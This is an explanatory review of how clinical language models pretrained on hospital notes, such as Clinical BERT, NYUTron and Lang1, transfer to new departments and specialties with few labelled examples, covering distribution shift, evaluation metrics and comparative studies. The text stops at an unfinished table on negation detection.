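# How well clinical language models pretrained on hospital records transfer to new departments with few labelled examples

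## Clinical language models, and what changes when one moves to a new department

A clinical language model is a language model trained on text that includes clinicians' notes about patients. Hospitals and researchers use these models to find diagnoses and drugs in free text, sort notes into categories, and predict events such as death in hospital or readmission within 30 days. Most are trained first on a very large set of unlabelled notes, then on a smaller set that people have labelled for one task.

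The second stage is the hard one for a department that wants its own model. A rheumatology clinic or a rehabilitation ward may have thousands of notes on file, but labelling them usually takes an expert's time, so the department will have a few hundred labelled notes at most and quite often none. The obvious solution is to use a model that another hospital or specialty has already trained, but published results disagree on how well this works. *A Review of Recent Work in Transfer Learning and Domain Adaptation* (Laparra, Mascio and colleagues, 2021) surveyed research from 2018 to 2020 and described adapting these models to specialties with many rare words and little training data as still an open question.

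### Pretraining and fine-tuning

In pretraining, a model learns to predict hidden words or the next word in unlabelled text. The correct words are already in the text, so the training set can be as large as a hospital's archive.

BERT, a model design that Google researchers published in 2018, is trained to predict hidden words. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Health system-scale language models are all-purpose prediction engines*, used it to build NYUTron from the notes of NYU Langone Health in New York. They hid 15% of the tokens (words or pieces of words) and trained the network to predict each one from the text on both sides. For example, if "transferred" is hidden in "the patient was extubated and transferred to the floor", the network should learn to give that word a high probability. Other models are trained to predict the next token from only the text before it. Chatbots start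 out this way, and so does Lang1, a later family of models from the same hospital system, which Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe in *Generalist Foundation Models Are Not Clinical Enough for Hospital Operations*.

Both methods push down the same quantity, the average penalty for giving the correct token a low probability:

L = −(1/N) Σ log p(correct token | its context)

A model that predicts hidden words uses the text on both sides as context, while a model that predicts the next word uses only the text before it. For a next-word model, e raised to the power L is the perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among. Lower perplexity means the text is more familiar to the model. A team can compute perplexity on a new department's notes without any labels.

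Continued pretraining trains an existing model further on unlabelled text from the setting where the model will be used.

Fine-tuning is further training on labelled examples of one task. For NYUTron, the team replaced the layer that predicts hidden words with a linear classifier that had random starting weights. They then trained the whole network on discharge notes labelled by whether the patient came back within 30 days. For Lang1, the team kept the word-predicting layer, rewrote each task as a multiple-choice question, and turned the model's scores for the answer options into probabilities.

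In both cases fine-tuning changed the body of the network as well as its last step. The encoder, the part that turns a note into a list of numbers, can instead stay frozen while only the classifier on top learns. NYUTron's encoder produces 768 numbers, so a linear classifier for a yes-or-no task has 1,538 weights to set, against some 109 million if the encoder changes too. With a few hundred labels the smaller number is attractive, because a classifier of that size has less room to memorise its examples. But a frozen encoder cannot adapt. If it gives nearly the same numbers to two phrases that mean different things in the new department, the classifier has little to separate them with. *Large language models are powerful electronic health record encoders* (2026) used the frozen approach, turning coded records into plain text, running the text through general-purpose models, and feeding the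 resulting numbers to separate predictors.

### MIMIC-III

Much of the public work on clinical language models is based on one database, MIMIC-III. It covers only patients admitted to the critical care units of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston between 2001 and 2012. It contains about two million notes, including discharge summaries, nursing notes and radiology reports. Johnson, Pollard and colleagues (2016), in *MIMIC-III, a freely accessible critical care database*, count 38,597 adults and 7,870 newborns. The adults' median age was 65.8 years, and 11.5% of adult admissions ended in death in hospital. Diseases of the circulation were the main diagnosis in 36.6% of cases.

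MIMIC-III is popular more because researchers can get access to it than because of what it contains. Privacy law keeps most hospital notes inside the hospital. The MIMIC-III team removed names, dates and other identifiers, and they give the data free to researchers who complete a course on protecting human subjects and sign a data use agreement. Approval can take little more than a week. In *The shaky foundations of large language models and foundation models*, Wornow, Xu and colleagues (2023) reviewed 84 models built on health records or biomedical text, 50 of them language models, and found that almost all the language models trained on clinical text had used MIMIC-III. They also found that groups who trained on private records had mostly kept their models private, and that these models seemed to be better. However, the NYUTron team could download a version of GatorTron, one of the models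 listed as private.

Once a few MIMIC-III models were public, other researchers could build on them with little effort. Several already existed when *Hurtful Words* (2020) introduced another. The successor database, MIMIC-IV, is larger and adds emergency patients (*M3*, 2026), but it comes from the same Boston hospital.

### Three models that recur

Alsentzer, Murphy and colleagues (2019) released Clinical BERT in *Publicly Available Clinical BERT Embeddings*. They made one version by continuing to pretrain the general BERT model on MIMIC-III notes, and another by doing the same with BioBERT, which had already been trained on biomedical papers. The work took 17 to 18 days on a single graphics card, and they published the weights because some laboratories lacked the computing resources to do this themselves. They acknowledged as a limitation that all the notes came from intensive care at one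 institution.

| Model | Year | Parameters | Pretraining text | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical BERT | 2019 | about 110 million | About 2 million MIMIC-III notes, added to the general or biomedical text behind its starting model | Hidden words |
| NYUTron | 2023 | 109 million | 4.1 billion words: 7.25 million notes from four New York hospitals, 2011–2020 | Hidden words |
| Lang1 | 2026 | 100 million, 1 billion or 7 billion | 80 billion tokens of NYU Langone notes, 2003–2023, mixed with 627 billion tokens of web text | Next word |

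Clinical BERT and NYUTron are almost the same size, so they differ mainly in their training data. NYUTron was trained on notes from many departments across a whole hospital system. It accepts at most 512 tokens, and the team cut off any text beyond that limit in discharge notes. This limit matters for any department with long notes.

### What changes between departments

Call the department or hospital where a model was trained the source setting, and the one it moves to the target setting. Let x be a note and y its label, for instance "readmitted" or "not readmitted". Each setting has a joint distribution P(x, y), which gives the probability of meeting a particular note together with a particular label. There are two ways to write it:

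P(x, y) = P(x) P(y|x) = P(y) P(x|y)

Distribution shift is any difference in P(x, y), the joint distribution of notes x and labels y, between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. This distribution can be factored as P(x)P(y|x) or as P(y)P(x|y). P(x) describes which notes occur, and P(y|x) is how likely each label is for a given note. P(y) is how common each label is, and P(x|y) describes what the notes look like for patients with that label. *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts* (Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues, 2025) divides shift into three kinds, according to which factor has changed.

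Covariate shift is a change in P(x) while P(y|x) stays the same, so the notes differ but a given note still implies the same outcome. *Considerations for Quality Control Monitoring of Machine Learning Models in Clinical Practice* (2024) gives the example of a hospital that updates its diagnostic screening, after which some laboratory values appear less often in the records. A model that relied on those values then has less information, even if each value still means the same thing. Shifts in P(x) are large even between similar units. *Evaluating deep learning sepsis prediction models in ICUs under distribution shift* (2026) compared three intensive-care datasets in pairs and found that 37–60% of the 48 measurements examined had clearly different distributions.

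Label shift is a change in P(y) while P(x|y) stays the same. The outcome becomes more or less common, but the notes of patients who have it look as they did before. Readmission within 30 days follows about 11% of discharges in the NYU data that the Lang1 team used, and 6% in their MIMIC-III data. Suppose, for the sake of the arithmetic, that nothing else differed. Bayes' rule then says that the odds for every note should shrink by the same factor, the ratio of the two base odds:

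(0.06/0.94) ÷ (0.11/0.89) ≈ 0.52

A patient whose note implied a 30% risk in New York would have a risk of about 18% in Boston with the same note, but a model moved without correction would still predict 30%. In reality, the two groups of patients also differ in many other ways, since all MIMIC-III patients have been in intensive care.

Concept shift is a change in P(y|x) beyond what this correction for base rates accounts for, so that the same words now imply a different outcome or label. *Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support* (2026) describes how it could arise at a hospital that intervenes earlier than the one where a model was trained. Two patients in the same physical state then have different chances of getting worse, because one gets treatment sooner. Their records may look normal at the moment of prediction.

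Medical statisticians have their own names for the three kinds of shift, which *Comparison of Methods for Incorporating Related Data When Developing Clinical Prediction Models* (2026) lists as case-mix shift, event-rate shift and predictor–outcome association shift. A move to a new department usually involves more than one of them. Distinguishing them is still useful to a department with many notes and few labels, because each takes different data to detect. Thousands of unlabelled notes are enough to detect a change in P(x). The base rate can often come from administrative records, when the hospital already counts the outcome, such as death or readmission. Detecting a change in what the words imply requires comparing notes with their true labels, and the department has few of those.

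### How to score a model

The usual measure for risk prediction is the AUC (or AUROC), the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1, though many papers print it as a percentage. The AUC depends only on the order of the predictions, so it stays the same if every predicted risk doubles, or if all the odds shrink by 0.52 as in the readmission example.

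Calibration, which the AUC does not measure, is how closely predicted probabilities match observed rates. In a well-calibrated model, about 20% of the patients given a 20% risk have the event. A model can keep its AUC in a new department but lose its calibration, and a ward that acts on risks above a fixed threshold will then act on too many patients or too few. *Source-Only Transportability of Engineered ECG Features for Healthy-Versus-Myocardial Infarction Classification* (2026) shows the effect with heart tracings instead of notes. The researchers moved a classifier from hospital data to a public dataset and chose a new threshold using labels from the new data. This raised balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy in each class, from 0.580 to 0.682 without changing the ranking of the patients.

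Papers often report F1 for models that assign categories. Precision is the share of the model's positive calls that are right, recall is the share of actual positives it finds, and F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). Macro F1 averages this over the classes, so rare classes count as much as common ones. If 90 of 100 notes are negative and a model calls all 100 negative, its accuracy is 90% but its macro F1 is 0.47, because its F1 on the positive class is zero.

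These measures can give quite different impressions of the same model. In a live trial in early 2022, NYUTron predicted readmission with an AUC of 78.7%. At the team's chosen threshold of 7% predicted risk, it identified 82.3% of the patients who were readmitted, but only 20.6% of its alarms were correct. Together, these figures give an F1 of 0.33 for the readmitted class.

The choice of test notes also matters. A temporal test set contains only notes written later than all the notes used for fine-tuning, as the notes in a real deployment would be.

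### Three meanings of transfer

Researchers use "transfer" for three procedures that need different amounts of local labelling.

A department can take only the pretrained model and fine-tune it on its own labelled notes. The model has already been trained on clinical text, but it must learn the task entirely from the department's labels. In the NYUTron paper, Jiang and colleagues recommend this approach to groups that cannot afford the computing for pretraining.

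A department can also take a model that another site has already fine-tuned for the same task and run it unchanged. It then needs labels only to check whether the model works. But the model carries over the source setting's base rate and its link between words and outcomes, so label shift and concept shift both directly affect the predictions. Using another site's fine-tuned model differs from zero-shot use, in which a model is run on a task without any labelled examples of it from anywhere.

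The remaining option is to fine-tune the already fine-tuned model further, using labelled examples from the site where it will be used. The local labels then only have to correct what the model learned elsewhere. *Machine learning generalizability across healthcare settings*, a study of COVID-19 screening at four hospital trusts of Britain's National Health Service, compared this with using a ready-made model unchanged. It also tested keeping the model's weights fixed and adjusting only the decision threshold to suit local data. That adjustment uses information from the target setting, so a good result from it is weaker evidence that a model can be reused unchanged than it may seem.

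The NYUTron team tested more than one of these procedures in a single experiment. They pretrained models on notes from a Manhattan hospital, a Brooklyn hospital or the whole system, fine-tuned each on readmission labels from Manhattan or Brooklyn, and tested them at both. The results for models pretrained in Manhattan but fine-tuned and tested in Brooklyn show how useful another hospital's pretrained model is when the labels are local. Testing Manhattan fine-tuned models in Brooklyn shows how well they work at a new hospital without further training. No model was fine-tuned again at the new hospital, so the experiment gives no direct evidence on what a few hundred local labels would add to a model already fine-tuned for the task.

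## What pretraining on intensive-care notes contributes in other settings

Most public clinical language models were pretrained on intensive-care notes from Boston, in the MIMIC-III database. A department choosing a model to fine-tune on its own labels therefore needs to know whether that pretraining helps with notes from settings such as an eye clinic or a psychiatric ward. Two studies appear to disagree. *Clinically relevant pretraining is all you need* (Bear Don’t Walk, Sun and colleagues, 2021) found that models pretrained on one hospital's notes did as well at another hospital as models pretrained there, and generally better than models pretrained without clinical text. *An Eye on Clinical BERT* (Harrigian, Tang and colleagues, 2023) found that Clinical BERT had no advantage over ordinary BERT on ophthalmology notes.

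### Equal amounts of text from two hospitals

Bear Don't Walk's team at Columbia University built three models that differed only in their clinical pretraining text. The team started each model from PubMedBERT, a version of BERT pretrained on biomedical articles, and continued pretraining it on about 255 million tokens of clinical notes. One model used MIMIC-III notes from intensive-care units in Boston, another used intensive-care notes from Columbia's own medical center, and the third used a random sample of Columbia notes from all settings. If the amounts of text had differed, a model pretrained on more text might have looked like a better match for the task.

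The team fine-tuned and tested every model on two tasks at both hospitals. In diagnosis coding, the model decides which of the hospital's 50 most common billing codes apply to a note. Only 24 codes appeared on both hospitals' lists. In social-history classification, the model labels smoking, illicit drug use and housing, and marks whether the note documents the patient's sexuality and sexual history. The team expected social history to vary by place. For example, a clinician may record homelessness by naming a local shelter, whose name would mean little at another hospital.

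| Task | Hospital | Training notes | Validation notes | Test notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis coding | Columbia | 28,000 | 14,000 | 12,000 |
| Diagnosis coding | Boston | 24,000 | 1,600 | about 3,300 |
| Social history | Columbia | 3,000 | 625 | 689 |
| Social history | Boston | 91 | 37 | 56 |

The tests measured average precision, which summarises how precise a model remains as its threshold drops and it finds more of the true cases. The three clinical models scored about the same on all four tests. They beat ordinary BERT and PubMedBERT on three tests and tied with them on the fourth. All three clinical models started from PubMedBERT, so their lead over it comes from the extra round of training on clinical notes.

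The Columbia general model did slightly better than the Columbia intensive-care model on coding at Columbia, where the notes came from all settings, and slightly worse on coding in Boston, where they came from intensive care. Matching the setting may therefore help a little, but Bear Don't Walk and colleagues judged these differences too small to matter.

The Boston social-history result is much weaker evidence than the rest because the test set had only 56 notes. The team computed a 95% interval by randomly resampling these notes 1,000 times, but such intervals are wide with so few notes. As a rough guide, a model that is right on 80% of 56 notes has a 95% interval for its accuracy of about 70% to 90%. Results for categories with only a few positive notes are even less certain. A test of this size could show that a model had failed badly in Boston, but it could easily miss a five-point difference.

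The intervals also reflect only the choice of test notes. Every model learned from the same 91 training notes, and a different 91 might have changed the models' ranking. However, overlapping intervals do not prove that two models perform equally well. Because all the models were tested on the same notes, an interval for the difference between two models would have been a more sensitive check than comparing their separate intervals.

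The Columbia coding test, with 12,000 test notes, is far more precise. It shows that a model pretrained on Boston intensive-care notes can match locally pretrained ones on notes from across a New York hospital. But each model was also trained on 28,000 labelled notes, enough to make up for many weaknesses in its pretraining. The study's task with few labels gave an imprecise result, and neither task matches the situation of a department with 200 labelled notes.

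### Clinical BERT in an eye clinic

Harrigian and colleagues at Johns Hopkins wanted to follow patients with diabetic eye disease, but much of the information they needed, such as severity, appeared only in free text. They wrote search patterns to find mentions of 19 clinical concepts, including retinal detachment and injections into the eye. A classifier then had to determine which eye each mention concerned, whether the problem was current, and what type or grade it was. Two eye specialists, a resident doctor and an optometrist, labelled 736 encounters from 348 patients. The team grouped the labels into 14 classification tasks.

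They split the data by patient, so that text copied from one visit to the next could not appear in both the training and the test set. All scores below are macro F1, averaged over the 14 tasks and five splits.

The team first compared Clinical BERT with ordinary BERT as downloaded. When the team fine-tuned the whole network, Clinical BERT scored .74 and ordinary BERT .75. With the encoder frozen, they scored .67 and .65, neither significantly better than the .62 scored by a simple rule that gave each phrase its most common label in the training data. Clinical BERT's pretraining on intensive-care notes was therefore of little use in the eye clinic until the team fine-tuned the encoder.

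The averages hide large differences between tasks. Clinical BERT scored .91 to the other model's .83 in grading the earlier, non-proliferative stage of diabetic retinopathy, but .53 to its .71 in grading the later, proliferative stage. The intervals were wide, and Clinical BERT's on the later stage was .36 to .77. A team that tested the models on only one of these tasks could have reported a clear win for either model, depending on the task.

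In the second experiment, the team continued pretraining both models on about 192 million tokens of eye notes from patients outside the labelled set, then fine-tuned them as before. Both models rose to .82 with full fine-tuning, and to .70 and .71 with frozen encoders. All four gains were statistically significant. With full fine-tuning, continued pretraining raised ordinary BERT's score for identifying the correct eye from .84 to .92. With a frozen encoder, the score reached only .60 even after continued pretraining, so the model still needed full fine-tuning to connect a finding with the correct eye.

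In the third experiment, the team tested how much unlabelled text this takes by repeating the continued pretraining with 1,024 and 16,384 examples from the eye notes.

| Unlabelled eye notes used | BERT, frozen | Clinical BERT, frozen | BERT, fully fine-tuned | Clinical BERT, fully fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | .65 | .67 | .75 | .74 |
| 1,024 examples | .67 | .69 | .75 | .77 |
| 16,384 examples | .69 | .71 | .80 | .81 |
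| Full set | .70 | .71 | .82 | .82 |

With 16,384 examples, both models came within two points of their best scores. The team counted the full set as 1.8 million sequences of up to 128 tokens. If the examples were counted the same way, 16,384 is about 1% of the text, an amount many departments would have on file.

The table's strongest evidence for Clinical BERT comes from full fine-tuning with 1,024 examples, which improved its score significantly, to .77, while ordinary BERT stayed at .75. When pretrained on the 16,384 examples, Clinical BERT met the stopping rule after 6,200 steps and ordinary BERT after 6,800. Pretraining on intensive-care notes may therefore help a model slightly when local text is very scarce, but Harrigian and colleagues considered the differences too small for a firm conclusion.

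In the last experiment, the team started with random weights instead of pretrained ones and trained the network on the eye notes alone, once with BERT's vocabulary and once with a vocabulary learned from those notes. A model's vocabulary is its fixed list of words and word pieces. BERT and Clinical BERT share a vocabulary drawn from general English, so they break many specialist terms into fragments. A vocabulary learned from eye notes can store the common terms whole.

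With BERT's vocabulary, the model that started from random weights scored .77 after full fine-tuning. With the local vocabulary it scored .81, close to the .82 scored by the models that started from BERT or Clinical BERT. Ordinary BERT was pretrained on about 3.3 billion words of books and Wikipedia, so a much smaller amount of text from the right department nearly made up for skipping that step. The team ran each kind of pretraining only once because of the computing required, so a one-point gap could be due to chance.

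*The Word and the Way* (He, Frei and Schmitt, 2026) compared similar options for German: continuing from a general German model, starting from random weights, and starting from random weights with a medical vocabulary. It concluded that training from scratch works well for highly specialised clinical text, while continued pretraining suits medical text in more ordinary language. This fits the result from the eye clinic. But the German team had 1.8 billion words to train on, about 40% of them from MIMIC-IV notes translated from English. A department with a small archive has more reason to start from an existing model.

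### How both results can hold

The two studies overlap less than their titles suggest. Bear Don't Walk and colleagues found evidence that clinical models with different sources of pretraining text perform alike, and that clinical models outperform non-clinical ones. Harrigian and colleagues tested only one ready-made clinical model, so their first experiment cannot show whether clinical models perform alike, but it is evidence against the claim that any clinical model will beat a non-clinical one. They presented their findings as a limit on an argument by Lehman and colleagues, also from 2023, that clinical tasks need models pretrained on clinical text.

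The studies differ on how much pretraining on local notes helps. At Columbia, a model pretrained on Columbia notes did no better than one pretrained on Boston notes. In the eye clinic, ordinary BERT with continued pretraining on local notes scored .82, while Clinical BERT, whose clinical notes all came from Boston, scored .74. The two studies' starting models were not identical, but that is unlikely to explain why one found an eight-point gap and the other almost none.

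The difference between the source and target settings is a more likely reason. General notes from a New York hospital and intensive-care notes from Boston both cover heart failure, pneumonia, diabetes and smoking, so the Boston model had already seen most of this language in pretraining. Eye notes describe a single organ in great detail and use abbreviations that are rare or mean something else in other departments. A model pretrained on intensive-care notes has probably seen very few that grade retinopathy or track injections in each eye separately.

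The tasks also differ. To assign a diagnosis code, a model has to recognise that a disease appears somewhere in a document. Bear Don't Walk's team split each note into as many as ten chunks and combined the average score over the chunks with the highest one, so a single clear passage could largely determine the result. The eye tasks require the model to interpret a particular mention. A note may record an injection in the right eye today and another planned for the left eye in two weeks, and the model must match each detail to the correct treatment. General medical vocabulary helps less with this than experience of how eye doctors write.

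In the eye study's first comparison, the 95% intervals ran from .69 to .79 for Clinical BERT and from .70 to .79 for ordinary BERT, so the study could also have missed a real advantage of two or three points for either model. The significance tests used 70 paired scores, one for each task in each division of the data. These scores were less independent than the tests require because the divisions reused many of the same training patients. Still, the same design detected gains of seven and eight points from local notes, so any benefit from intensive-care notes was probably much smaller.

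A MIMIC-III model is therefore a reasonable default for general hospital notes. A department whose specialty has its own vocabulary has little reason to expect such a model to outperform a good non-clinical one, and more reason to use its own unlabelled notes.

### Ready-made models in other specialties

Psychiatry is another specialty far from intensive care. In *Suicide Phenotyping from Clinical Notes in Safety-Net Psychiatric Hospital Using Multi-Label Classification*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2024) labelled 500 evaluation notes from a psychiatric hospital in Houston for suicidal thoughts, suicide attempts, self-injury and exposure to another person's suicide. They fine-tuned four models on 400 notes at a time and tested them each time on the other 100.

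BERT reached an F1 of .70, and the version of Clinical BERT built on BioBERT reached .72. MentalBERT, whose pretraining text came mainly from mental-health forums on Reddit, reached .74. RoBERTa, a general model with BERT's architecture but longer training on more varied text, scored highest at .78. Better general pretraining therefore added eight points to BERT's score, compared with two from intensive-care notes. The rarest label, exposure to suicide, appeared in 22 notes. Neither BERT nor Clinical BERT identified any of them correctly, and RoBERTa's F1 on that label was .05.

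This result complicates the dispute over Clinical BERT, because non-clinical models vary in quality. Clinical BERT has the strengths and weaknesses of the 2018 BERT design, so even when it beats ordinary BERT by a small margin, a newer general model may beat both. *Evaluating Encoder and Decoder Models for Extended Clinical Concept Recognition* reports something similar for Japanese. On an external set of disease names, a general model scored .794 and a medical one .788, a difference well within the variation between runs. The two models were pretrained on very different amounts of text, 362 GB against 0.56 GB, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of medical content.

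Clinical BERT had a much larger advantage in *Data-Efficient Language Model for Assessing Pulmonary Embolism Diagnostic Certainty From Radiology Reports*, where the task was to judge from a report how certain the radiologist was of a clot in the lung. With limited training data, Clinical BERT reached an F1 of .87, while BioBERT and a large version of RoBERTa scored between .26 and .52. The researchers credited the similarity between their reports and MIMIC-III, which contains radiology reports. This explanation is plausible and agrees with the argument about distance. However, the weaker models did worse than conventional classifiers, and their AUCs ranged from .71 down to .40, where .50 is chance. These low scores suggest that fine-tuning partly failed, so the gap probably overstates what the clinical notes contributed.

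Results from newer clinical encoders remain inconclusive. In *BioClinical ModernBERT*, Sounack, Davis and colleagues (2025) continued pretraining ModernBERT on biomedical articles and 20 clinical datasets, then compared the result with the original on five tasks. ModernBERT is a 2024 encoder that accepts 8,192 tokens, compared with 512 for BERT. The table gives F1 scores for the smaller version of each model.

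| Test text | ModernBERT | BioClinical ModernBERT | Link to the new pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-III notes, patient conditions | 48.4 | 58.1 | Same database |
| Sample medical notes, social history | 53.1 | 58.5 | Same collection |
| MIMIC-II nursing notes, identifying details | 78.3 | 82.7 | Same hospital |
| Seattle chest X-ray notes, changes in findings | 94.0 | 95.1 | Other hospitals' chest X-ray reports |
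| Biomedical abstracts, chemicals and proteins | 89.5 | 89.9 | Same source |

The three largest gains came on text from a collection or hospital that also supplied pretraining text. The Seattle notes are the only clinical test from a separate source, and the gain there was about one point, though scores were already near 95, which left little room to improve. Chest X-ray reports were also well represented in pretraining, so this test doesn't measure transfer to a new specialty either. Sounack and colleagues wanted to reduce the field's dependence on one hospital, but they acknowledge that MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV still made up over 95% of their clinical text. The results show that continued pretraining helps on familiar kinds of notes, but we can't tell from them how the model would do in an eye clinic.

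The broadest evidence for clinical pretraining comes from a Dutch study that did not use intensive-care notes. Bosma, Dercksen and colleagues (2025), in *The DRAGON benchmark for clinical NLP*, pretrained models on about four million reports from one non-academic hospital group and tested them on 28 tasks from five other centres. They averaged scores across five model designs, with 1 meaning perfect agreement with the human labels. General models scored .734, general models with continued pretraining on the clinical reports scored .756, and models pretrained only on the clinical reports scored .770. Both clinical approaches were significantly better than the general models, but the difference between the two was not significant.

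This result, based on far more tasks, supports Bear Don't Walk's finding that clinical pretraining can transfer from one hospital to others. Two features of the study limit how far the result extends. Nearly all the tasks used radiology or pathology reports, so the source and target settings were probably similar in content. Also, of the five general models, two were multilingual, two were English and only one was specifically Dutch, so part of the gain may have come from learning Dutch.

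### Whether the starting model still matters after local pretraining

In the eye clinic, the difference between Clinical BERT and ordinary BERT disappeared once both had continued pretraining on local notes. Agarwal, Wood and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of hospital-specific domain adaptation on BERT-based models to classify neuroradiology reports*, found the same with a wider range of models. They started from eight models, including general BERT and RoBERTa, models pretrained on scientific papers, Clinical BERT, and two RadBERT models, each pretrained on more than four million American radiology reports. The task was to classify brain MRI reports from two London hospitals as normal or abnormal. All 2,179 labelled reports used for training came from one of the hospitals.

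Every model improved after continued pretraining on unlabelled London reports. With all 194,467 reports, average balanced accuracy reached 97.0% at the hospital that supplied the labels and 95.5% at the other, and the eight models no longer differed significantly. Even the RadBERT models, which had started closest to the task, improved with local text and then did no better than the others. Scores this high leave little room for differences, so a harder task might still have separated the models. But it is striking that the result agrees with the one from the eye clinic, given how much the two specialties and their tasks differ.

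The London team also varied the amount of local text, using RoBERTa. Each doubling of the number of reports raised accuracy by about the same amount. Scores in the eye clinic levelled off sooner, with little gain beyond 16,384 examples. A department has no reliable formula for how much text is enough, but in both studies the first tens of thousands of examples or reports improved results much more, per note, than the later ones.

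Smaller projects in other languages also found gains from local text. *NLP modeling recommendations for restricted data availability in clinical settings* compared a multilingual model, a general Spanish model and a clinical Spanish model on three tasks. The clinical model was best on two of them before any local pretraining, and all three models improved after continued pretraining on the provider's own notes. *Clinical entity-aware domain adaptation in low resource setting for inflammatory bowel disease* reports a modest gain on Dutch notes. Standard continued pretraining raised F1 from 72.84% to 74.93%, about two points, compared with seven or eight in the eye clinic.

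## Using a fine-tuned model in another specialty without new labels

A department with no labelled notes can use a model fine-tuned in another department. A hospital that cannot release its notes may still be able to release a model trained on them. Laparra, Bethard and Miller (2020) argue in *Rethinking domain adaptation for machine learning over clinical language* that most research on transfer ignores what hospitals are able to share. In published tests of models reused this way, results range from no loss in performance to scores not far above guessing.

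### Cancer, heart and lung diagnoses in one hospital

*Quantification of BERT Diagnosis Generalizability Across Medical Specialties Using Semantic Dataset Distance* (Khambete, Su and colleagues, 2020) tests transfer between specialties within the same hospital. It uses 2,955 sentences from MIMIC-III, each naming a cancer, heart or lung diagnosis. Two annotators with medical training labelled each sentence yes, no or maybe, according to whether the patient had the disease. For example, "No episodes of tachycardia at this time" was labelled no, and a sentence saying heart failure "cannot be excluded" was labelled maybe.

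The team made seven training sets of 631 to 783 sentences each: one for each of the three specialties, one for each pair and one for all three. They fine-tuned SciBERT, a BERT model pretrained on scientific papers, on each set and tested each of the seven resulting models on seven test sets with the same mixes. Models trained on one specialty had a mean AUC of .92 on that specialty, .87 on mixed test sets that included it, and .83 on test sets that left it out.

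Individual results outside the home specialty vary much more than the steady drop in performance that those averages suggest. The table shows AUCs from the study's supplement, averaged here over the three labels.

| Training sentences | Tested on cancer | Tested on heart | Tested on lung |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | .97 | .89 | .88 |
| Heart | .76 | .88 | .90 |
| Lung | .76 | .84 | .92 |
| Cancer and heart | .95 | .87 | .91 |
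| Cancer and lung | .95 | .92 | .91 |
| Heart and lung | .77 | .89 | .93 |
| All three | .97 | .91 | .95 |

Most of the loss comes from testing the heart and lung models on cancer sentences, where they scored about 21 points below the cancer model. In the other transfers between single specialties, the transferred model scored within four points of the model fine-tuned on the target specialty. The cancer model did slightly better on heart sentences than the heart model did.

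The cancer test set also differed in document type. All its sentences came from discharge summaries, which supplied only 3% of the heart sentences and 4% of the lung sentences. Most of the heart and lung sentences came from nursing notes and radiology reports. Testing the heart and lung models on cancer sentences therefore changed both the specialty and the document type, and the experiment cannot separate the two effects. Khambete and colleagues found that SciBERT's numerical representations of the sentences grouped more by note type than by specialty, so the document type may have mattered more.

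The drop in performance also depended on the label. On cancer sentences, the heart model had an AUC of .73 for "yes" and .62 for "no", but .93 for "maybe", almost as high as the cancer model's .94. Perhaps clinicians express doubt in similar words whatever the disease. When the team set each model's threshold to find 90% of the "no" sentences, 94% of the cancer model's "no" predictions on cancer sentences were correct, compared with 13% of the heart model's. But only 9% of the heart model's "no" predictions were correct on heart sentences, so transfer doesn't fully explain its low precision on cancer sentences.

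Training on more specialties raised the average score on every test set, although the total number of training sentences stayed about the same. The model trained on all three specialties matched or beat each single-specialty model on that model's own specialty, with about a third as many training sentences from that specialty. Part of the average gain arose because a broader training set is more likely to include the tested specialty. When the tested specialty was absent from training, a model trained on two other specialties scored only one or two points higher than the better of the two single-specialty models. A department choosing between borrowed models should still prefer one trained on several specialties, but it shouldn't expect that breadth to make up for the absence of its own specialty.

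The study has other limits. Khambete and colleagues suspected that SciBERT's pretraining text contained a disproportionate number of cancer papers, which could have helped the cancer model. All the notes came from intensive care at one hospital, where many patients have both heart and lung disease. Annotators labelled most sentences yes in the first round, so the team used a preliminary model to find more that looked like no or maybe, and the annotators checked them. These added sentences may be easier for a similar model than a random sample. The team also divided the data by sentence, and the 1,120 cancer sentences came from 752 notes. Sentences from one note could therefore appear in both the training and test data, which would favour models tested on their own specialty.

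### NYUTron's results by department

Jiang and colleagues measured NYUTron's performance at predicting readmission by clinical department on a temporal test set. The AUC was about 80% across all departments. It was 90.1% in neurology, while in internal medicine it was 68.0% for non-oncology notes and 63.8% for oncology notes.

These results do not measure transfer to an unseen specialty, because the team had fine-tuned NYUTron on notes from across the hospital system. They do show that a gap of more than 20 points can exist between departments even within that system. A department that adopts a model because of its overall AUC may therefore get much better or much worse performance than that figure. The team also excluded discharge notes from rehabilitation, dialysis and palliative care because these were not acute admissions, so the readmission results do not cover those departments.

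Jiang and colleagues warned that the causes of such differences can be very complex and left them for later work. One possible contributor is that an overall AUC compares patients from different departments, so a model scores higher if it recognises that one department's patients return more often than another's. That knowledge does not help it rank patients within a single department. Readmission may also be harder to predict from any note in internal medicine, where patients often have several illnesses at once. Testing a model fine-tuned only on internal medicine notes would help to settle this. If it also scored about 68%, the difficulty would probably lie in the task and not in NYUTron.

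The same team also compared hospitals, which is closer to a test of transfer. At both the Manhattan and Brooklyn hospitals, models fine-tuned on the hospital's own labels outperformed models fine-tuned on the other's.

### Negation detection, a task that looked solved

Clinicians often mention a disease or symptom to rule it out. Negation detection is the task of telling "no wheezing" from "wheezing", and any system that collects diagnoses from notes depends on it. The best-known method, NegEx, looks for phrases from a fixed list, such as "no" or "denies", near the name of a finding, and uses no machine learning.

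*Negation detection in Swedish clinical text* cites one evaluation in which NegEx averaged 97% precision over ten types of clinical text, and another in which its precision on pathology reports ranged from 19% to 84%, depending on the section of the report. Many published systems had scored above 90%, and many practitioners considered negation detection solved despite these early signs that precision could vary widely.

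Wu, Miller and colleagues (2014), in *Negation's Not Solved*, tested the same methods on four collections of labelled text:

- SHARP contains radiology notes about arterial disease from the Mayo Clinic and breast cancer notes from a Seattle health system.
- i2b2 contains mostly discharge summaries, from three institutions.
- MiPACQ mixes Mayo Clinic notes about colon cancer with medical encyclopedia articles and questions from doctors.
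- The NegEx test set contains sentences from six types of report at the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center.

The team ran the NegEx rules unchanged and trained a support vector machine, an older kind of classifier, on features such as the words around a finding. The table gives F1 scores as percentages.

| Method | SHARP | i2b2 | MiPACQ | NegEx test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
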